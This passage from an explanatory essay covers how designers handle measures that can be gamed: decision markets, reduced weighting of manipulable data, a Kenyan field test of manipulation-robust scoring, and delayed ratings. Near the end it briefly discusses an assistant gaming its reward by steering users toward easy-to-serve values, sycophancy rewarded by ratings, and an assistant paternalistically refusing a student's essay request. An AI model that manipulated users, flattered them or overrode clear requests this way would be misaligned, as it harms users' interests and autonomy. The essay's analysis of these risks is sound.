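A decision market would be harder to attack in this way if it paid on something like national income over a whole year than if it paid on a small organisation's turnover, which traders can increase by trading among themselves. Choosing options at random can make this problem worse, because the scaling that encourages honest forecasts also gives anyone who has bet on or against an option more to gain by interfering with the result. In the earlier example, once the manager has hired B, the difference between B finishing on time and finishing late is worth $24,000 to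 the trader, 20 times the $1,200 it would be worth without the scaling.

### Combining preferences with predictions

Futarchy uses votes to define the goal and bets to choose the policy. Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, instead use both to make each decision. They consider a group choosing between projects that also affect outsiders. For example, the shareholders of a non-profit corporation might vote on a plan that affects the climate.

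Suppose project 1 is worth a total of $100,000 to the members and $10,000 to outsiders, while project 2 is worth $80,000 to the members and $50,000 to outsiders. Project 2 is better overall, by $130,000 to $110,000, but members voting for their own benefit would favour project 1.

Members first forecast each project's effect on outsiders, for example through a prediction market. They then buy votes, and the total cost rises with the square of the number they buy, so two votes cost four times as much as one. The organisers add simulated voters who represent the predicted effect on outsiders. A project with more votes is more likely to win, but every project has some chance, so the organisers can scale the payoffs from forecasting as Chen and colleagues recommend. Members then can't increase their expected forecasting income by changing how they vote. They might still give a false forecast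 to help their favourite project, but if the forecasting stakes are large enough, they would lose more than they could gain.

With two projects, Monroe and Waggoner prove that the expected welfare in equilibrium falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction proportional to

T^(−2/5),

where T is the total welfare from the best project divided by the largest value that any one member places on a project. If T becomes 32 times as large, this limit on the loss falls to a quarter of its previous size. The method therefore works best when no member has a large personal stake compared with the total. Neither stage is perfectly honest in equilibrium, although the forecasts come very close to the truth.

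An earlier method by Schoenebeck and Tao also collects preferences and information together, but it is designed to choose the option most people would prefer if they were fully informed. As with any majority vote, that option doesn't always produce the highest welfare.

Monroe and Waggoner's guarantee assumes that members know how much everyone values each project, and the organisers need some of this information too. Like the VCG mechanism described earlier, the method measures welfare in money, which gives richer people more influence. The organisers must also observe the chosen project's effect on outsiders to pay the forecasters. Monroe and Waggoner acknowledge that the organisers may have to use a proxy for this effect, in which case market prices would again fail to reflect whatever the proxy leaves out. The model also assumes that members can't change a project's effects after betting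 on them, so a real version would need a measure that is hard to manipulate.

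## What can a designer do when every available measure can be gamed?

Polymarket made its Bitcoin contract harder to manipulate by replacing a single closing price with an average. Many designers have no replacement that simple. A search engine has to rank pages by features that website owners can edit, and a lender has to judge borrowers by records they can tidy up before applying. Designers in this position can give the measure less weight or look for one closer to the goal.

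### Giving the data less weight

Early stopping and small bonuses limit how hard anyone optimizes for a proxy. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a different reason for restraint. People have less incentive to distort data when a decision depends less on it, so the data becomes more accurate.

Suppose a shop wants to score products by their true quality, but sees only ratings that sellers can inflate. The score is β times the rating. Sellers inflate more when the shop gives ratings more weight, and some are better at it than others, so

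rating = quality + β × gaming ability.

In a numerical example from Frankel and Kartik, put here in terms of a shop, quality and gaming ability are independent and each has a variance of 1. If both also average zero, the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between score and quality, is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from scoring good and bad products too much alike, and the second is the error from gaming. A shop would have a total error of 1 whether it ignored ratings (β = 0) or took them at face value (β = 1), although taking them at face value would produce no error if nobody gamed them.

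A shop that notices the gaming will probably collect new data and estimate the weight again. If sellers have responded to a weight of β, the weight that best fits the resulting data is 1/(1 + β²). Starting from 1, the shop would move to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settle near 0.68, where new estimates no longer change the weight and the error is about 0.318.

But the error is lowest, at 0.289, when the weight is about 0.59. At 0.68, the shop interprets the ratings as well as anyone could, and the whole error arises because gaming has made them less informative. At 0.59, that part of the error falls to 0.258, but the shop adds 0.031 by deliberately relying on the ratings less than they now deserve. Frankel and Kartik prove that some reduction from the settled weight always helps in their model. A very small reduction barely worsens the shop's interpretation of the data, but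 it discourages gaming straight away.

### Keeping to the lower weight

The shop will be tempted to go back on this policy. When sellers expect a weight of 0.59, the ratings they produce would justify a weight of 0.74. Switching without warning would cut the error to 0.258, but the error would rise to about 0.37 once sellers adjusted. The lower weight works only if the shop can commit to it and sellers believe the shop will keep it.

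Competition makes it difficult to hold down the weight on a measure that can be gamed. A bank that uses credit records less fully than its rivals will misjudge more borrowers, and it is too small to change how borrowers behave. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competing banks to end up at the settled weight. They suggest that university admissions may become less accurate as more colleges compete, because each college will use test scores as fully as it can. A government rule or an agreement among colleges could hold the weight down. A large search engine or shopping site can do so alone, because website owners and sellers respond specifically to its rules.

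The gain in the example is only about 9% of the error, and it depends on sellers differing in their ability to game. If they all inflated their ratings by the same amount, the shop could subtract that amount. When quality and gaming ability are independent, the best weight is at most about 21% below the settled weight, however easy gaming is.

The gain can be much larger if the sellers of the worst products are the best at gaming, which is plausible for fake reviews. In an extreme case, using the settled weight is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best committed weight removes nearly all the error.

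The advice reverses if gaming ability is itself worth finding. A college, for example, may value the persistence that helps a student prepare for a test. With the same variances as before, it should put more weight on scores than the settled amount if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what it is looking for. An employer that benefits from the extra effort may also want a higher weight. A government that minds the time people waste gaming its rules has a further reason to choose a lower weight.

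### A field test in Kenya

Real scoring rules combine many measures, some harder to game than others. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) estimates how hard each measure is to game and builds those estimates into the scoring rule. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how each person used their phone. Kenyan lenders use similar apps to set credit limits, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them. One offer was worth up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted a high income.

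To measure how hard each behaviour is to game, the researchers first paid people to change one randomly chosen behaviour at a time, such as 3 shillings per text sent. They assumed that each further change is harder than the last. If a rule pays b cents per action, a typical person changes the behaviour by b/c, where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. They later estimated c at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, so texts are about 14 times easier to manipulate.

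Fitting a standard statistical method to people's ordinary phone use produced a rule for income that deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. By the model's estimates, a typical person who knew the rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only one extra call. The rule adjusted for manipulation therefore cut the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters, but the weight on calls by only 13%. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

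The researchers then used both kinds of rule to pay people, for income and several other characteristics. They showed some participants the exact formula and a calculator for working out their earnings. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a revised version of the paper, report these errors across all the characteristics:

| Typical error in the payments | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
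|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody changed their behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Participants did not know the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants knew the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Publishing the adjusted rule instead gave an error only 9.3% higher than keeping the standard rule secret. This matters where the law requires openness, as in the European Union, whose data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Secrecy worked in this experiment as long as participants didn't know the formula. Most of the estimated changes in their behaviour were then in the opposite direction to the one it rewarded.

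The test is unusually realistic, because people with money at stake responded to rules that the researchers had fixed in advance. But phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule predicted income well. For income alone, the adjusted rule's advantage when the formula was published was $0.19, well within the margin of error. Each offer lasted only a week. The researchers used focus groups to find the easiest ways to game each behaviour and discussed these with participants, but borrowers who shared tips for years would probably find more.

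### What it costs to measure gaming

A designer has to learn how people will respond to a rule before adjusting it. Björkegren and colleagues think experiments like theirs are probably infeasible in many settings. They also asked 177 people, including academics, research staff and online workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by these predictions had a 0.75 correlation with the measured costs.

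In an online appendix to the revised paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) used a survey with hypothetical questions to estimate how hard behaviors are to manipulate. The answers implied that calls are only about 1.4 times as hard to manipulate as texts, while the experiment had found a ratio of about 14. Even so, their model predicts that an income rule based on the survey estimates would keep about four-fifths of the improvement when published. For a rule that guessed people's intelligence, it predicts no improvement from the survey estimates, though even the experiment's estimates would have helped very little. Nobody has tested the survey-based rules on people.

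The usual alternative is to keep a rule secret and retrain it when people start gaming it. In the shop example, retraining settled quickly, but it doesn't always. The 2020 paper includes a simulation chosen to show how badly retraining can go. The standard rule's squared error rose from about 0.27 before any gaming to nearly 4,000 when people responded. Retraining reduced it to 626, then to 8, but after 1,000 rounds it was still slightly above the adjusted rule's error. When each new rule was trained on only the latest data, the process never settled and swung between high and low weights on the behaviour that was easiest to game.

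### Rules that allow for falsified scores

A designer can choose a rule that accounts for some people falsifying their scores, instead of reducing the score's weight. In some countries, families give false addresses to get into popular schools, and doctors have put patients on stronger treatments to move them up the organ waiting list. In a preliminary paper, *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) study what a designer should do when submitting a true score is free and submitting a false one is costly.

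Suppose a selective course wants every applicant whose true test score is at least 60. A place is worth $2,000 to each applicant, and faking costs $100 a point, so applicants will fake up to 20 points. A cutoff of 60 would admit everyone with a true score of 40 or more. A cutoff of 80 would admit exactly the applicants the course wants, because those with true scores below 60 would have to fake more than 20 points to reach it. But everyone admitted with a true score below 80 would have submitted a false score, and an applicant with a true score of 60 would have spent $2,000 on faking, the full value of the place.

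The course could remove the reason to fake by admitting applicants by lottery, with the chance of a place rising steadily from zero at a score of 50 to 100% at 70. Each faked point then costs $100 and adds five percentage points to the chance of a place, which is also worth $100, so applicants gain nothing by faking. But the designer has to choose between accurate decisions and scores that aren't faked, because the lottery turns away half of the applicants who score 60 and admits a quarter of those who score 55.

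Perez-Richet and Skreta find that, in more general cases, the designer may do best by asking people to submit falsified scores. The designer could also ask applicants about things they can freely misstate, such as their tastes, and apply a different rule to each answer. Under certain conditions, the researchers show, these questions don't help, so the designer can publish a rule based on scores and let people decide what to submit. This is true, for example, when the designer insists on a rule that gives nobody a reason to cheat.

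Their framework lets the cost of faking differ between people. In the example, if some applicants could fake for $50 a point, those with true scores as low as 40 would reach the cutoff of 80. Among applicants with true scores below 60, that cutoff would then mostly select for skill at faking. The designer also has to decide whether to count the harm from faking itself, which is serious if it means giving a patient unnecessary treatment.

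### Measures closer to the goal

None of these rules helps when people report honestly but the question measures the wrong thing. A user who gives a flattering answer five stars may mean it. Giving that rating less weight reduces the reward for flattery, but the developer still needs something else to aim for.

A designer can wait before asking people what they think. A shop could ask buyers to rate a product three months after buying it, and an AI developer could ask users whether last month's advice turned out well. A designer can also ask a more reflective question, such as whether people are glad they spent an evening watching videos. YouTube partly does this with its survey ratings.

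Such signals can disagree with immediate ratings. In the three-week experiment on personal advice, the sycophantic assistant got better ratings, but its users ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives. The benefit of switching to a slower signal is still an inference, because none of the experiments described earlier trained one system on engagement and another on a slower signal and compared how their users fared. Asking people later also isn't always enough, since a student could still be glad months afterwards to have kept a TikTok account, but only because everyone else had one.

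### The case against short-term signals

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues argue that AI developers rely too much on immediate satisfaction. Developers who use ratings and comparisons of single answers assume that what people prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them and society over time. The researchers call the neglect of longer-term effects "alignment myopia".

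Evidence suggests that a benefit AI users notice at once may come with a cost that builds up slowly in each of four parts of their well-being: thinking and learning, relationships, emotions, and their sense of identity and control. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, AI brought early gains in productivity, but expertise gradually eroded. A specialist asked to rate each answer would probably have reported the time saved but had no way to report the lost skill. Other costs appear only when many people use AI, for example if their ideas become more alike.

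The cited evidence is mixed. AI companions can reduce long-term loneliness among people who already have some social contact, but they can also make people dependent. Carefully designed AI tutoring may support learning, while unguided use of AI can harm it. A developer therefore can't assume that whatever pleases users now will hurt them later.

Much of this research is about the effects of using AI rather than the effects of training it on short-term ratings. A doctor could lose skills by relying on an assistant trained purely for accuracy. Denton and colleagues accept that training is only one of many causes. Their argument is strongest for habits such as flattery, which ratings can reward directly. For lost skills, changing how people use the assistant might help more than changing the signal it learns from.

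They also warn that a measure covering a longer period can have the same fault as counting clicks. Some recommendation platforms switched from clicks to measuring whether users keep coming back, and treated this as a sign of long-term satisfaction. But people can also return out of compulsion or because their friends are there.

### Slower, sparser and still open to gaming

Long-term effects take time to observe, and Denton and colleagues point out that they are hard to trace to a particular model behavior because so much else in people's lives changes too. The methods that work best, such as diaries and surveys that follow the same people over time, are hard to run at scale, and the results usually arrive too late to influence the model they describe. The people who respond may also not be typical of everyone who used the product, since those who were badly disappointed may have stopped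 using it.

Adding random noise to the shop model shows when a slower measure is worth having. Suppose sellers can inflate ratings given three months after purchase only a quarter as much as ordinary ones. If v is the variance of the noise in a product's average rating, the error becomes

(1 − β)² + β⁴/16 + vβ².

Suppose the noise in one buyer's delayed rating has a variance of 4, so that averaging n ratings gives v = 4/n. The shop has so many ordinary ratings that their noise is negligible. With the best committed weight in each case, the errors are:

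| What the shop uses | Lowest error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ratings | 0.29 |
| 10 delayed ratings per product | 0.30 |
| 40 delayed ratings per product | 0.13 |
| 40 delayed ratings, after sellers learn to inflate them as easily as ordinary ones | 0.32 |

A measure that is harder to game helps far more than choosing the weight carefully, which only lowered the error from 0.318 to 0.289, but the shop might as well keep the ordinary ratings if it gets too few responses. If sellers eventually learn to inflate the delayed ratings just as easily, the shop ends up worse off than before, because it now has both gaming and noise. It could use both measures and adjust their weights as it learns how much sellers game each one.

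Companies can train a model on a small number of survey answers to predict how everyone else would answer, as YouTube does. But the predictions are another proxy, so the company would need to keep surveying people to notice when its system had started to exploit the model's mistakes.

### Describing what people value

A single number also leaves out why someone made a choice. A person may put their career ahead of their relationships out of ambition or because of pressure from others. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which record what people care about in a more structured way than a ranking does.

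Such a model would have to separate values such as love or responsibility from passing tastes and addictions. It would also have to represent shared norms and goods, such as trust within a community, as well as individual wants. Finally, it would have to include the reasons behind a value, so that a system could apply the value in a new situation. For example, someone might value health in order to be around for their children, and an assistant with this information could give better advice than one with only the person's ranking of two diets. In another example, an assistant learns that a user means vitality and joy by "health", not the longest possible life.

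Edelman and colleagues are also concerned with how information changes as it passes between institutions. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommendation software, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for investors. A better survey would fix only the first step if the company still judged its staff by that count.

Developers already write down values in plain language in the principles and guidelines they give models. Edelman and colleagues think this is too loose, because vague principles can fail in unfamiliar cases. For instance, a moderation system that follows a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming one. But they describe their alternative as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. Nobody has yet shown that an assistant built this way serves its users better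 than one trained on ratings.

It is also unclear who should decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues say their approach does not impose any one view of a good life, and compare it to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not what it can say. Yet treating someone's scrolling as compulsion is a judgement that the person may reject. They reply that every method involves such judgements. Nobody can ask about every possible preference, and choosing which questions to ask requires some idea of what matters. That is a good reason to state the judgement openly, but it doesn't settle who should make it.

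Delayed ratings raise the same worry about paternalism. An assistant that refuses to write a student's essay at two in the morning, because students are usually grateful later, puts a prediction about the student ahead of a clear request. Denton and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that ideas of well-being differ between cultures. They want developers to say whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values. With a delayed rating, the user still judges the assistant, but by then the assistant may have changed what the user thinks, and a user who has come to depend on it may be sincerely grateful for its help.

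Richer descriptions of values would also give people new things to game. If a platform promoted videos that seemed to support "real connection", creators would learn to present their videos that way, much as they once changed video lengths to increase watch time. An assistant rewarded for serving a user's stated values could score well by leading the user to state values that are easy to serve. A detailed description might make such tricks easier to spot than a star rating would, but someone would still have to check how the users were doing.
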